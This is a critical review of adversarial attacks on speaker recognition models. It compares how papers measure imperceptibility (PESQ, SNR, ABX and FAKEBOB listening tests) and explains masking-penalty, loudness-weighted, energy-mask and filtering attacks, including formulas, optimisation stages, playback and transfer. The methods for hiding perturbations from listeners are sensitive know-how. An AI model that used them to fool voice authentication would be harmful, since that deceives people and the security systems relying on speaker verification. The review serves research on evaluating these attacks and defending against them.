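One sentence in the paper describes the Carlini-Wagner recordings as "more perceptible" than those from PGD and FGSM. This must be a slip, because the Carlini-Wagner recordings have higher PESQ scores in the paper's graph, and its conclusion says they have the best perceptual quality.

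When Jati and colleagues tested attacks on a single recording at an ε of 0.2, FGSM and PGD had PESQ scores below 1.5. The infinity-norm Carlini-Wagner attack scored about 3.4 at an SNR of 10 dB. That score is high for such a strong perturbation and suggests that much of the perturbation either coincided with loud speech or lay at frequencies that PESQ gives little weight, but Jati and colleagues didn't investigate this.

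By contrast, the SincNet attack of Li and colleagues had a PESQ score of only 1.09 without the size and phoneme terms. Its reported SNR was 18.56 dB, but the true value is 9.3 dB if their formula doubled the result. In that case, it scored 2.3 points lower than the perturbation at 10 dB, despite a similar SNR. If the reported figure is correct, the weaker perturbation has the worse score. The speech and the models were different, and the two groups may have used different forms of PESQ, which could explain part of the gap.

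Neither paper states whether it used the narrowband or the wideband form. Narrowband is more likely, because both cite the original narrowband standard and Jati and colleagues give the narrowband range, -0.5 to 4.5. Li and colleagues print 0.5 to 4.5, probably with a minus sign missing. However, both groups worked with speech sampled at 16,000 Hz, to which the wideband form also applies.

The choice between narrowband and wideband PESQ matters most for the SincNet attack because its perturbations were strongest between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz. Narrowband PESQ is almost completely insensitive to that region, which also lies just above the range the ITU designed wideband PESQ to cover. The score of 4.2 for the main untargeted attack is therefore poor evidence about the strongest part of the perturbation.

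Li and colleagues take the concentration of energy at high frequencies as a sign that those frequencies matter a great deal to speaker recognition. But the published spectrum comes from a model trained with a phoneme term in its loss, so the attacker network may instead have moved energy to the frequencies where it disturbed the phoneme recogniser least. A spectrum from a model trained without this term would help to separate the two explanations.

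Whether anyone would hear this perturbation depends largely on its SNR, which is uncertain. If the SNR is 57.2 dB, as reported, and the speech is at 65 dB SPL, the perturbation would be at about 8 dB SPL, which is around or below the threshold of hearing even in a silent pause. At 28.6 dB, the lower possible figure, it would be at about 36 dB SPL. If most of that power lay between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, it would be roughly 25 dB above a young listener's threshold at those frequencies, and vowels would do little to mask it. An older listener might still not hear it, and a telephone handset would remove most of it.

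### Quality is not the same as audibility

The ITU designed PESQ to assess telephone networks and speech codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission. Its developers tuned and tested it against listeners' ratings of the faults these systems produce, including coding distortion, lost packets and line noise. An adversarial perturbation resembles some of these faults, particularly when it sounds like a steady hiss, but an attacker computes it from a neural network's gradients. Neither Jati and colleagues nor Li and colleagues check whether PESQ predicts listeners' ratings of such noise.

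PESQ also predicts how people would rate a recording's quality without hearing the original, which is different from whether they can hear a perturbation. They may give a high rating to clear speech with a faint hiss, even though they hear the hiss clearly. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the high SNR and PESQ score that their perturbations are small enough to be imperceptible. A PESQ score of 4.2 supports only the weaker claim that the speech sounds good.

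Lan and colleagues list the perturbation's norm and its SNR among the measures of imperceptibility, but call human perception the most direct measure. Jati and colleagues say that a panel of listeners can be more accurate than PESQ, but that using one is slow and expensive.

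## What have listening tests found?

Papers use "imperceptible" for three claims: that listeners can't tell the altered recording from the original, that they don't hear noise in it, or that they still take it for the same speaker. The first is the strictest, because a recording that listeners can't tell from the original can't sound noisier or like a different person. But a recording with an obvious hiss can still sound like the original speaker.

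Researchers usually test whether listeners can tell two recordings apart with an ABX test. The listener hears the original and the altered recording in either order (A and B), then one of them again (X), and says which one X was. Guessing gives 50% correct. If listeners hear the difference in a share d of the trials and guess in the rest, they get 50% + d/2 right, so a result of 54% means they heard a difference in about 8% of trials. Researchers can also ask whether two recordings are the same or different. This test needs some identical pairs to show how often people report a difference that isn't there. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022), 9 of the 30 pairs were identical.

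To test for noise, researchers play one recording at a time and ask listeners whether it is noisy. This test has no fixed chance level, so the answers must be compared with those for unaltered recordings. To test for identity, researchers play two recordings and ask whether the same person is speaking in both. This test needs two baselines: genuine pairs from one speaker and pairs from different speakers.

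### Telling the altered recording from the original

Kreuk and colleagues ran an ABX test with 50 pairs and eight listeners, who answered correctly 54% of the time. Li and colleagues used the same numbers of pairs and listeners for their attack on i-vector systems and got 51.5%. Both groups concluded that listeners could not distinguish the recordings.

Vadillo and Santana (2020) got very different results in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*. They attacked a model that recognises spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop" and made five universal perturbations for each command. Their 18 participants each heard clips from one of three loudness groups and completed six ABX trials.

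| ABX test | Limit on the perturbation | Trials | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreuk and colleagues | 0.2 to 0.3, on features | 400 | 54% | 49–59% |
| Li and colleagues | 1, on log power spectra | 400 | 51.5% | 47–56% |
| Vadillo and Santana, quiet clips | l2 norm of 0.1, on samples | 36 | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Vadillo and Santana, medium clips | l2 norm of 0.1, on samples | 36 | 91.7% | 78–98% |
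| Vadillo and Santana, loud clips | l2 norm of 0.1, on samples | 36 | 55.6% | 38–72% |

The first two intervals were calculated for this report by assuming that every answer is independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even without that extra uncertainty, the result of Kreuk and colleagues is compatible with listeners hearing a difference in up to 18% of trials, and the interval for loud clips includes 44%.

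A result close to chance is weak evidence that a perturbation is inaudible, especially in a small test. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) describes an ABX test of an attack on systems that detect synthetic speech, with 25 pairs and 19 usable sets of answers. The answers did not differ significantly from guessing, and the paper concludes from this that the attack fools human listeners. An average close to chance can also hide individual listeners who hear the difference. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), 15 audio researchers with high-quality equipment compared 12 pairs. Their average score was not significantly above 50%, but individual scores varied substantially.

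The two tests on speaker verification also provide little evidence about attacks on the waveform, because both groups altered acoustic features and then rebuilt the audio. Kreuk and colleagues rebuilt the originals too, using the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which estimates the missing phase. This made the comparison fair, but any reconstruction artefacts in both versions may have masked the perturbation. The speech was also sampled at 8,000 Hz, so it contained nothing above 4,000 Hz.

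Li and colleagues limited the change in the log power spectrum to 1. They do not give the unit, but it is probably the decibel, because they also tested limits up to 50, and a change of 50 in the natural logarithm would multiply the power by more than 10²¹. A change of 1 dB raises the amplitude of each frequency component by about 12% or lowers it by about 11%, which corresponds to an SNR of roughly 19 dB before the conversion to audio.

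That perturbation is strong, but its level follows that of the speech at every frequency and in every frame, much as the shaped noise in the 1993 music demonstration followed the music. FGSM and PGD perturbations of the waveform are not shaped this way, so the 51.5% result does not show that listeners would fail to hear them at 19 dB, or even at 30 dB.

Vadillo and Santana perturbed the samples themselves, so their test is more relevant here, even though their model recognised words rather than speakers. They do not report SNRs, but we can estimate a minimum. If the samples lay between -1 and 1, an l2 norm of 0.1 over a one-second clip of 16,000 samples is an RMS level of at most 0.0008. They sorted the clips by mean absolute amplitude in decibels, apparently on the 16-bit integer scale. On the scale from -1 to 1, medium clips have a mean absolute amplitude of about 0.01 to 0.1, and loud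 clips have a higher one.

A signal's RMS level is never lower than its mean absolute amplitude, so the SNR was at least 22 dB for the quietest medium clips and at least 42 dB for all the loud ones. It was above 30 dB for more than half of the medium range, measured in decibels. Listeners made three mistakes in 36 trials on these clips, so they probably heard many perturbations that were weaker, relative to the speech, than a typical FGSM or PGD perturbation at an ε of 0.002.

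This comparison is limited because only six people heard each loudness group, and because a universal perturbation may have a different spectrum from one made for a single recording. Vadillo and Santana chose universal perturbations because these need more distortion. In early trials with DeepFool, which looks for a small change to one recording, they found the perturbations "undoubtedly imperceptible", but this was their own impression and not a result from the listening test. It is plausible that the weakest Carlini-Wagner perturbations are imperceptible, since they are far weaker than those of FGSM.

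### Whether FAKEBOB's recordings sound noisy

Chen and colleagues tested noise and speaker identity, but not whether listeners could tell an altered recording from its original. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and let them choose one of two questionnaires. They did not tell participants what the study was about or record their age, region or first language.

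The noise questionnaire contained 12 original recordings and 15 adversarial ones made from other originals. Participants heard each recording and answered "clean", "noisy" or "not sure". Three silent clips served as an attention check. Chen and colleagues received 135 questionnaires and discarded 27 that failed the check, leaving 108.

Listeners heard noise 10.7% of the time in the original recordings and 20.2% of the time in the 12 adversarial recordings made at an ε of 0.002. The paper gives these figures as percentages of participants, but they are almost certainly percentages of answers, because they fit the total of 1,296 answers (108 × 12) and don't correspond to any whole number of the 108 participants.

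The perturbation roughly doubled the reports of noise. If listeners would have called 10.7% of the adversarial recordings noisy even without the perturbation, they noticed it in about one in ten of the rest. Chen and colleagues do not state the SNR of these recordings, but their attacks at this budget averaged about 30 dB.

The other three adversarial recordings had an ε of 0.1 and a high confidence margin, and listeners called them noisy in 84.8% of answers. Chen and colleagues chose these three from recordings that still fooled the system after playback through a loudspeaker. The 12 with an ε of 0.002, which most listeners called clean, came from recordings that fooled the system only as files.

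Chen and colleagues compare the 84.8% with the 83% in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), which presents an attack that uses masking. In the 2019 study, listeners heard noise in 6% of clean recordings and in all adversarial recordings made without masking. Similar percentages don't mean that the perturbations are equally audible, because the listeners, recordings and playback conditions differed.

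The strong perturbations also give some idea of how sensitive the FAKEBOB test was. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, attacks at an ε of 0.1 had an average SNR of 2.2 dB, meaning the perturbation's RMS level was 78% of the speech's. If the three recordings in the noise questionnaire had similar SNRs, it is surprising that participants did not call them noisy in 15% of answers. Some may have used poor loudspeakers or not considered the sound background noise.

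The attention check only required recognising silence, so a person listening on a laptop in a noisy room could pass it and still easily miss a hiss at 30 dB. The listening test in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), by contrast, took place in a soundproofed chamber with headphones. A result of "mostly clean" from uncontrolled equipment is a poor guide to what a careful listener would hear, although such equipment may be realistic for someone who hears a voice over the phone.

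The small number of recordings is a separate problem. Because 108 people judged the same 12 recordings, we know fairly precisely how this group heard those 12, but much less about other speech at the same budget. Vadillo and Santana's results show how much the choice of recordings can matter. Their participants also rated single clips for naturalness, from 1 (clearly perturbed by an artificial sound) to 5 (no artificial perturbation). Among quiet clips, 86.9% of the adversarial ones scored 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the clean ones. Among loud clips, the adversarial ones scored 4 or 5 slightly more often than the clean ones.

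Some researchers accept audible noise as long as listeners understand the words. *SirenAttack* (2019), another paper on attacking speech command models, asked people on Mechanical Turk to listen to 20 normal and 20 adversarial clips. They recognised the command in 93.5% of the normal clips and 92% of the adversarial ones, and nobody heard the attacker's target command. The paper concludes that the attack is stealthy. It barely affected which words people heard, but 38.5% of the participants found the adversarial clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy.

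### Whether the speaker sounds the same

FAKEBOB's second questionnaire tested whether people still hear the original speaker in adversarial recordings. Chen and colleagues used one normal recording each of two men and one woman as references. They paired each reference with nine other recordings: three normal ones of the same speaker, three adversarial ones made from that speaker's voice, and three of other people. Participants marked each of the 27 pairs "same", "different" or "not sure". Three extra pairs, each with a man's and a woman's voice, served as an attention check, which 161 of 172 questionnaires passed.

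Participants judged 54.6% of the adversarial pairs to come from the same speaker, compared with 53.7% of the normal pairs. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that people cannot tell the speakers of normal and adversarial recordings apart.

The baseline is weak because listeners answered "same" for only 53.7% of the pairs of genuine recordings from one person. They still did better than guessing, since they answered "different" for 86.5% of the pairs with two different people. If the perturbations had made the voices sound like someone else's, the share of "same" answers should have fallen from 53.7% towards 13.5% or less. It did not fall, which is reasonable evidence against a large change in perceived identity. A small change would be hard to detect with three speakers and nine adversarial recordings.

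The strong perturbations seem to have had some effect. For the adversarial recordings that survive playback, 54.0% of answers were "different", compared with 42.2% for normal pairs. For those that do not, 64.9% of answers were "same", more than for unaltered speech. A perturbation is unlikely to make a speaker easier to recognise, so this result is probably due to the particular recordings.

These figures do not agree with the stated design either. The paper reports that six of the nine adversarial pairs contained recordings that survive playback and three did not. If 54.0% of answers for the six were "different", at most 46.0% were "same". The other three pairs had 64.9% "same" answers, so the overall share could be at most 52.3%, but the paper gives 54.6%. Either the split or one of the percentages is wrong, so the comparison between strong and weak perturbations is less reliable than the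 overall result.

Chen and colleagues also describe the 54% from Kreuk and colleagues' ABX test as very close to the 54.6% from their own FAKEBOB study, but the two numbers have opposite meanings. The 54% is the share of correct answers, which an attacker wants to be as low as 50%. The 54.6% is the share of pairs that listeners attributed to one speaker, which an attacker wants to be high.

Neither questionnaire let participants compare an adversarial recording with its original. In the identity test, each reference was a different recording of the speaker, so the results cannot show whether listeners could hear the perturbation. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the attack "reasonably human-imperceptible", which combines a result about noise with a result about identity.

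Li and colleagues write that at a perturbation limit of 20 in the log power spectrum, people can hear a small noise but still recognise the speaker as the same. This is an observation rather than a measured result, because their ABX test covered only a limit of 1.

### Distortion measures compared with listeners' answers

Vadillo and Santana's perturbations should have been acceptable by the usual measure. Earlier papers on attacks against speech recognition compared the peaks of the perturbation and the speech, as Carlini and Wagner do, and treated anything below -32 dB as acceptable. The perturbations for spoken commands averaged between -40 and -48 dB, and about 90% or more of the clips for each command were below the limit.

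Vadillo and Santana then divided each clip into the spoken word, defined as the continuous stretch containing 95% of its energy, and the background around it. They also compared mean amplitudes instead of peaks. Within the word, almost every perturbation was still well below -32 dB. In the background, most were above -32 dB, and about half were above -20 dB, or more than a tenth of the background's amplitude. One perturbation on their page of audio samples, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, measures -32 dB by the usual method and -7 dB by the one they propose.

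The study may have grown before publication. *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a summary on the security research site SoS-VO, reports 36 participants, twice as many as in the 2020 version.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that SNR, PESQ and similar measures generally track distortion consistently, but write that nobody knows how closely they correlate with human hearing. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), which presents an attack on speaker recognition, used a listening study to choose a quality measure, on the grounds that SNR and norms cannot directly reflect perception. In a much larger study of music, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), 200 volunteers with their own headphones compared original and perturbed clips from a set of 18,000 pairs. The researchers compared the answers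 with existing measures and concluded that the field needs a model closer to human perception.

Many attack papers still rely on measures alone, without listening tests. In their survey of nine attack papers, Lan and colleagues count listening experiments in five. One of the other four produces obviously noisy recordings, so not all of them make unsupported claims of inaudibility. But Lan and colleagues describe the recordings from all six optimisation-based attacks as sounding clean, although they found listening experiments for only three. One of the attacks without a listening experiment is AdvPulse, which adds a short universal perturbation to live speech. Lan and colleagues list its SNR as 8.3 dB, which puts the perturbation at 38% of the speech's RMS level.

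## Can a perturbation be shaped so that speech hides it?

A perturbation can be shaped so that speech hides it to some extent. In two listening tests, people judged shaped attacks to be closer to the original speech than other attacks with smaller perturbations. But both tests compared one attack with another, so neither shows that the shaped perturbation was inaudible.

The shaped attacks replace the single budget ε with a limit or penalty that changes with the speech.

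### A stronger perturbation that stays under the mask

Suppose a short stretch of speech has only two frequency bands, and the speech in each band hides any perturbation there that is at least 12 dB weaker. The levels in this example are invented.

| | Low band | High band | Both bands | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 60 dB | 30 dB | 60 dB | |
| Masking threshold | 48 dB | 18 dB | | |
| Flat perturbation | 25 dB | 25 dB | 28 dB | 32 dB |
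| Shaped perturbation | 45 dB | 15 dB | 45 dB | 15 dB |

The flat perturbation is 7 dB above the masking threshold in the high band, where a listener may hear it as a hiss. The shaped perturbation has 50 times as much power, so its SNR is 17 dB lower, but it stays 3 dB below the threshold in both bands.

Shaping helps the attacker only if the model responds to changes in the loud band. In this example, the attacker gains 20 dB in the low band but gives up 10 dB in the high band. If the model's decision depends mostly on the high band, the attack becomes weaker.

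### A penalty for energy above the threshold

In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition*, Wang, Guo and Xie (2020) used a masking threshold to attack an x-vector system, adapting the method from *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

They first compute the spectrum of the speech in overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds. A sound file doesn't determine how loudly someone will play it, so they assume that the strongest component reaches 96 dB SPL and shift all the other levels to match. In each window, they look for maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that exceed the threshold in quiet. Where several peaks lie within half a critical band of each other, they keep only the strongest. A masker at frequency j hides sounds at frequency i up to a level of

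T(j, i) = P(j) - 6.025 - 0.275 b(j) + S(j, i)

where P(j) is the masker's level in decibels and b(j) is its position on the Bark scale, which measures frequency in critical bands. S(j, i) describes how masking falls off on either side of the masker. At 1,000 Hz, or about 8.5 on the Bark scale, a masker hides sounds of its own frequency that are at least 8.4 dB weaker. To get the overall threshold T(i), Wang, Guo and Xie convert the threshold in quiet and the individual masking thresholds to powers, add them, and convert the sum back to decibels.

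The masking penalty is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds this threshold:

L_mask = average over i of max( P_δ(i) - T(i), 0 )

Here P_δ(i) is the perturbation's level at frequency i, on the same decibel scale as the speech. The flat perturbation in the example above has a penalty of 3.5 dB, the average of 0 and 7, and the shaped one has a penalty of zero. The attack minimises

L = L_speaker + α · L_mask

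where L_speaker is small when the model confidently names the target, and α sets the weight of the masking penalty.

The optimisation has two stages:

- Stage 1 ignores masking and looks for a small perturbation under an infinity-norm budget. The budget starts at 2,000, which is about 0.06 if the samples are 16-bit integers, and shrinks by a fifth after each success. This stage takes 3,000 steps.
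- Stage 2 starts from that perturbation, removes the infinity-norm budget and minimises the combined loss for 1,000 steps. The weight α starts at 0.05. It rises by a fifth when the attack succeeds, which puts more pressure on audibility, and falls by a fifth when the attack fails.

### What masking changed in the x-vector attack

Wang, Guo and Xie tested the attack on Aishell-1, a corpus of Mandarin speech, using 100 recordings from each of ten men and ten women. Another ten men and ten women were the targets. Without an attack, the model identified the speaker correctly in about 97% of the recordings and never misidentified the speaker as the assigned target.

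| Original speaker to target | Success after stage 1 | Success after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 72.6% | 98.5% |
| Man to woman | 73.8% | 97.6% |
| Woman to man | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| Woman to woman | 71.3% | 93.8% |

Wang, Guo and Xie also attacked 1,000 six-second pieces of classical music, trying to make the model identify each one as a chosen man. The attack succeeded 77.0% of the time after stage 1 and 91.5% after stage 2.

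They take stage 2's higher success as a sign that the masking approach works. But stage 2 also has 1,000 additional steps and no limit on individual samples, and either change could explain the improvement. Stage 1 is also a weak baseline because it lowers its budget every time it succeeds. With a fixed budget of 0.002, FAKEBOB succeeded on every recording against a different x-vector system.

Stage 1 had slightly better SNR and PESQ scores. Wang, Guo and Xie explain that masking hides a perturbation without reducing its energy. But when they played 20 pairs of attacked recordings to 30 people and asked which one sounded more like the original, listeners chose the stage 2 recording in 68.67% of the answers and the stage 1 recording in 11.33%, and had no preference in the other 20%.

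This is good evidence that shaping makes a perturbation less noticeable, but it doesn't justify the word "inaudible" in the paper's title. A listener could hear noise in both recordings and still prefer the one with less of it. Testing whether people can tell the stage 2 recordings from the originals would show whether the perturbation is inaudible.

Masking penalties are still in use. Kamel and colleagues describe VMask, another attack on speaker verification that uses masking. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) perturbs recordings to protect voices from cloning. It uses essentially the same masking penalty and also limits the perturbation's total energy by constraining its l2 norm.

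### Following the loudness of the speech

A simpler approach is to make changes expensive wherever the waveform is close to zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible black-box waveform-level adversarial attack towards automatic speaker recognition*, add this penalty to the attack's loss:

Σ |δᵢ| / ( |xᵢ| + c )

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A change of 0.003 costs about 0.01 at a sample of 0.3 but about 1 at a sample of 0.003. The paper prints the formula without the absolute value around δᵢ. Taken literally, that version would reward large negative changes, so the omission is probably a misprint.

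The attack is also limited to changing at most a third of the samples, each by no more than 0.003. For speech with an RMS level of 0.065, these two limits alone guarantee an SNR of at least 31.5 dB. The reported average is around 40 dB, so the perturbation is on average much weaker than the limits allow.

Zhang and colleagues find the perturbation by differential evolution, which needs no gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate perturbations and combines them to produce new ones. A new candidate replaces its parent only if its loss is lower. The method suits an attacker who sees only the model's scores, but each attack takes several minutes.

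The attack reached its target more than 69% of the time in every task, on GMM, i-vector and x-vector systems, with an average PESQ score of about 4.0. When Zhang and colleagues removed the loudness penalty, SNR and PESQ fell considerably and success rose slightly. They called the attack imperceptible but did not test that with listeners.

The penalty should be most useful in pauses. It reflects masking less accurately within a word because it applies to individual samples. Even a loud vowel crosses zero hundreds of times a second, and the penalty discourages changes at those moments even though the vowel masks them just as well as it does a few samples later. The penalty also does not account for frequency. A perturbation can grow and fade with a vowel and still produce a hiss at 7,500 Hz, where the vowel has little energy to hide it.

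### Perturbing only the strong parts of the spectrum

Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, choose where to perturb the recording by both time and frequency, but don't calculate a masking threshold. They divide the recording into 25-millisecond windows and measure the energy in each frequency bin. They set aside the top 5% of these values and take the highest remaining value as the peak. The attack perturbs only bins no more than 20 dB below this peak, including the top 5%.

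The paper's conclusion describes the attack as "targeting low-energy regions", but the paper's formulas set the perturbation to zero in low-energy bins. In the remaining bins, one formula multiplies the perturbation by the energy of the speech, while the algorithm gives it the same size in each bin at every step. The algorithm's version would be easier to hear, because a bin near the 20 dB cutoff has only a hundredth of the peak's power to hide the same change.

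Park and Kim compared their method with several attacks on LibriSpeech recordings from 116 speakers. They wanted to protect the speakers' privacy by making their voices unrecognisable, so a higher equal error rate means a more successful attack. The quality scores in the table are for ECAPA-TDNN, but those for the two ResNet models are almost the same.

| Attack | Equal error rate, ResNet34-L | Equal error rate, ResNet34-V | Equal error rate, ECAPA-TDNN | PESQ | SNR |
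|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% | 6.38% | | |
| FGSM | 41.67% | 41.67% | 43.16% | 2.61 | 27.7 dB |
| PGD | 43.48% | 40.06% | 41.66% | 2.84 | 29.9 dB |
| I-FGSM | 42.12% | 42.29% | 42.36% | 3.28 | 33.8 dB |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 42.78% | 40.40% | 42.29% | 3.69 | 34.8 dB |
| Energy mask, one step | 42.62% | 42.62% | 43.37% | 3.68 | 33.9 dB |
| Energy mask, 20 steps | 44.04% | 42.64% | 42.37% | 3.77 | 38.1 dB |

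All six attacks bring each model close to guessing, and their error rates on any one model differ by less than three percentage points. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction of attack success rates 20% higher than those of conventional methods. Any advantage of the energy mask must come from better sound quality.

The one-step energy mask scores 1.07 points higher than FGSM on PESQ, but its perturbation is 6 dB weaker because it leaves many bins unchanged. I-FGSM is a fairer comparison because its SNR is almost the same as the mask's. The mask still scores 0.40 points higher, which suggests the location of the perturbation matters as well as its strength.

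The mask's advantage nearly disappears against I-FGSM with momentum, which uses no mask and scores 3.69, slightly more than the one-step mask and only 0.08 less than the 20-step mask. The 20-step mask's SNR is 3.3 dB higher, so its perturbation has less power. Park and Kim did not run a listening test, so it is unknown whether anyone would hear an improvement.

Their budget of 0.0002 probably applies to the power spectrum, which their algorithm perturbs. It can't be a limit on waveform samples between -1 and 1, because for speech with an RMS level of 0.065, such a limit would give FGSM an SNR of at least 50 dB, and the table shows less than 28 dB. The budget therefore isn't comparable with those in the other papers.

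### Filtering the speech instead of adding noise

An attacker can also alter the speech itself. Lowering a recording's amplitude by 10% is a perturbation with an SNR of only 20 dB, but it adds no noise, and silent pauses stay silent.

O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues, in *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering*, do something similar for each frequency band separately. They divide a four-second recording into 63 frames and give each frame a filter that can strengthen or weaken each of 128 frequency bands. The attacker optimises these 8,064 filter settings instead of the recording's 64,000 samples.

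While the attack fails, each step changes the filters to bring the speaker embedding closer to the target's. Once it succeeds by a set margin, the steps instead bring the MFCCs of the filtered speech closer to those of the original. The MFCC loss serves a similar purpose to the phoneme term in the SincNet attack of Li and colleagues. Because the attack switches between the two losses, it doesn't need a weight such as α to balance them. A limit on the l2 norm of the filter settings prevents extreme filters.

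O'Reilly and colleagues compared filtering with their own implementation of the two-stage masking attack, testing both on a ResNet for speaker verification. They optimised both attacks to work after being played in a room, which requires stronger perturbations than an attack on a sound file.

| | Masking attack | Filtering attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulated rooms | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Success in a real room, 1 m from the microphone | 92.5% | 100% |
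| Success in a real room, 3.5 m from the microphone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Share of listeners' choices as closer to the original | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Largest change to a sample | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| l2 norm of the change | 1.97 | 6.59 |

The real-room tests used only 40 recordings per attack, so the difference at one metre amounts to three recordings. The two attacks are about equally effective.

O'Reilly and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the listening test. Each person heard 20 original recordings, each with its two attacked versions, and chose the version that sounded more like the original. They counted only the answers of people who passed four control questions with obvious answers. Listeners chose the version made by filtering about twice as often as the version made by masking, although filtering changed the waveform more than three times as much. If the speech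 had an RMS level of 0.065, the l2 norms correspond to SNRs of roughly 8 dB for filtering and 18 dB for masking.

These are large changes, and the paper claims only that filtering is less conspicuous. A listener who can compare the filtered recording with the original may well notice a different tone, but someone who hears only the filtered recording could attribute its tone to a cheap microphone. That may be enough for an attacker, since the person checking a recording rarely has an unaltered copy. Every listener in the test had the original as a reference, so the test did not measure whether people notice the filtering without it.

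A waveform budget is a poor measure of this kind of attack. A model that resists every change of up to 0.002 per sample may still fail when a filter changes some samples by 100 times as much.

### Why a masked perturbation may still be audible

Masking models are approximate, so a perturbation below the calculated threshold may still be audible. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* notes that listeners in earlier studies could detect attacks on speech recognition that used these thresholds. Its attack therefore lowers every threshold by 12 dB. In the two-band example, the thresholds would fall to 36 and 6 dB, and the shaped perturbation would exceed both by 9 dB.

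That attack also enforces the threshold strictly. After each step, it scales down every component of the perturbation that exceeds its threshold. Even so, it could make all four denoising models it targeted produce unintelligible speech. This suggests that an attack can still succeed under stricter masking, but attacking a speaker recognition model may require a different perturbation.

Wang, Guo and Xie's penalty is less strict because it averages over the 1,025 frequency bins in each window. A tone that exceeds the threshold by 20 dB in one bin adds only about 0.02 dB to the window's average, although a listener might hear it clearly.

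Long windows cause a different problem. The threshold applies to a whole 128-millisecond window, but speech may fill only the second half. A perturbation spread across the window can still satisfy the threshold, yet the part just before the word begins, where masking is weakest, may be audible. The method also applies the same formula to every masker, although noise can hide other sounds much better than a tone of the same level can.

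In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) attacked a model that removes noise from speech and measured how much relaxing the masking threshold helps an attacker. With the same limit on total energy, the word error rate for the attacker's chosen sentence was about 20% when the perturbation could exceed the threshold by up to 40 dB, compared with 137% when it could not exceed the threshold.

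A listener may play a recording more quietly than the calculation assumes, for example with its strongest component at 66 dB SPL instead of 96 dB. The perturbation is then also 30 dB weaker, so in pauses it is less likely to exceed the threshold in quiet. But quiet sounds mask higher frequencies less effectively than loud ones do. A threshold calculated for a vowel at 96 dB may therefore allow a perturbation, at frequencies above the vowel's strongest ones, that the same vowel doesn't mask at 66 dB.

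Masking a perturbation with speech may also make it easier to remove. MP3 encoders place their own errors where speech masks them, so compression, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested as a defence, could destroy a masked perturbation without changing how the speech sounds. A filtering attack might survive better, because an encoder has to preserve the balance of strong frequencies to keep the speech sounding right. Researchers could test this by compressing masked, flat and filtered recordings at the same bit rate and comparing how many still cause the model to make an error.

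## Do perturbations made for one model fool another or survive playback in a room?

Perturbations made for one model can fool another or survive playback in a room, but they work less reliably than against the original model. FAKEBOB's results for playback, and for transfer between different types of system, come mostly from recordings at 6 to 10 dB SNR, where the noise is plainly audible. Some transfer also occurs at 30 dB or above, mainly between models trained on the same data.

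### Why a perturbation can transfer

A perturbation changes a model's answer by moving the recording across a decision boundary. Each model has a direction in which a small change to the samples moves the recording toward that boundary fastest. Speaker recognition models are often trained on the same recordings and use similar front ends, so two of them may rely on similar cues. If they do, their directions partly align.

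Suppose a recording is 1 unit from model A's decision boundary and 2 units from model B's, measured along the shortest path to each. The cosine of the angle between the two paths is 0.4. The smallest perturbation that fools A has a length of 1, but it moves the recording only 0.4 units towards B's boundary, so B still identifies the speaker correctly. To fool B as well, the attacker must make the same perturbation five times as long, which lowers the SNR by 14 dB. Real boundaries curve, so this is only a rough guide.

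If the two directions were unrelated, their cosine in 48,000 dimensions would typically be about 0.005, and the attacker would need a perturbation more than 400 times as large. Transfer at moderate strength is therefore evidence that the models share something.

The attacks with the smallest perturbations should transfer worst, because they barely cross the source model's decision boundary. A Carlini-Wagner attack with a confidence margin of 0 is one example, whereas FGSM and PGD often go well past the boundary.

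Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In the example, a perturbation of length 3 made for either model moves the recording 1.2 units towards the other model's boundary, which is enough to fool A but not B.

In AS2T, Chen and colleagues tested transfer among 14 speaker recognition systems, covering five architectures, five training sets, four input types and two scoring methods. They found that transfer between two systems can be asymmetric. They argue that this challenges the usual explanation from image recognition, that perturbations transfer because models have similar decision boundaries, since similarity is symmetric. But asymmetry alone does not rule out that explanation, because transfer can differ between two systems whose boundaries lie in similar directions if one boundary is farther from the input than the other.

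Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of models affected transfer more than the attacker's budget, step size or number of steps. Perturbations usually transferred well between models of the same architecture.

### Any wrong speaker, on a model with the same training data

Jati and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between their small convolutional network and the larger x-vector-style network. They used untargeted attacks with an ε of 0.002 and an SNR of about 30 dB.

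| Source of the perturbation | Target | Accuracy without attack | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Large network | 87% | 40% | 36% |
| Large network | Small network | 98% | 16% | 8% |

The small network's accuracy on clean recordings is 98% here but 94% in the paper's main experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference.

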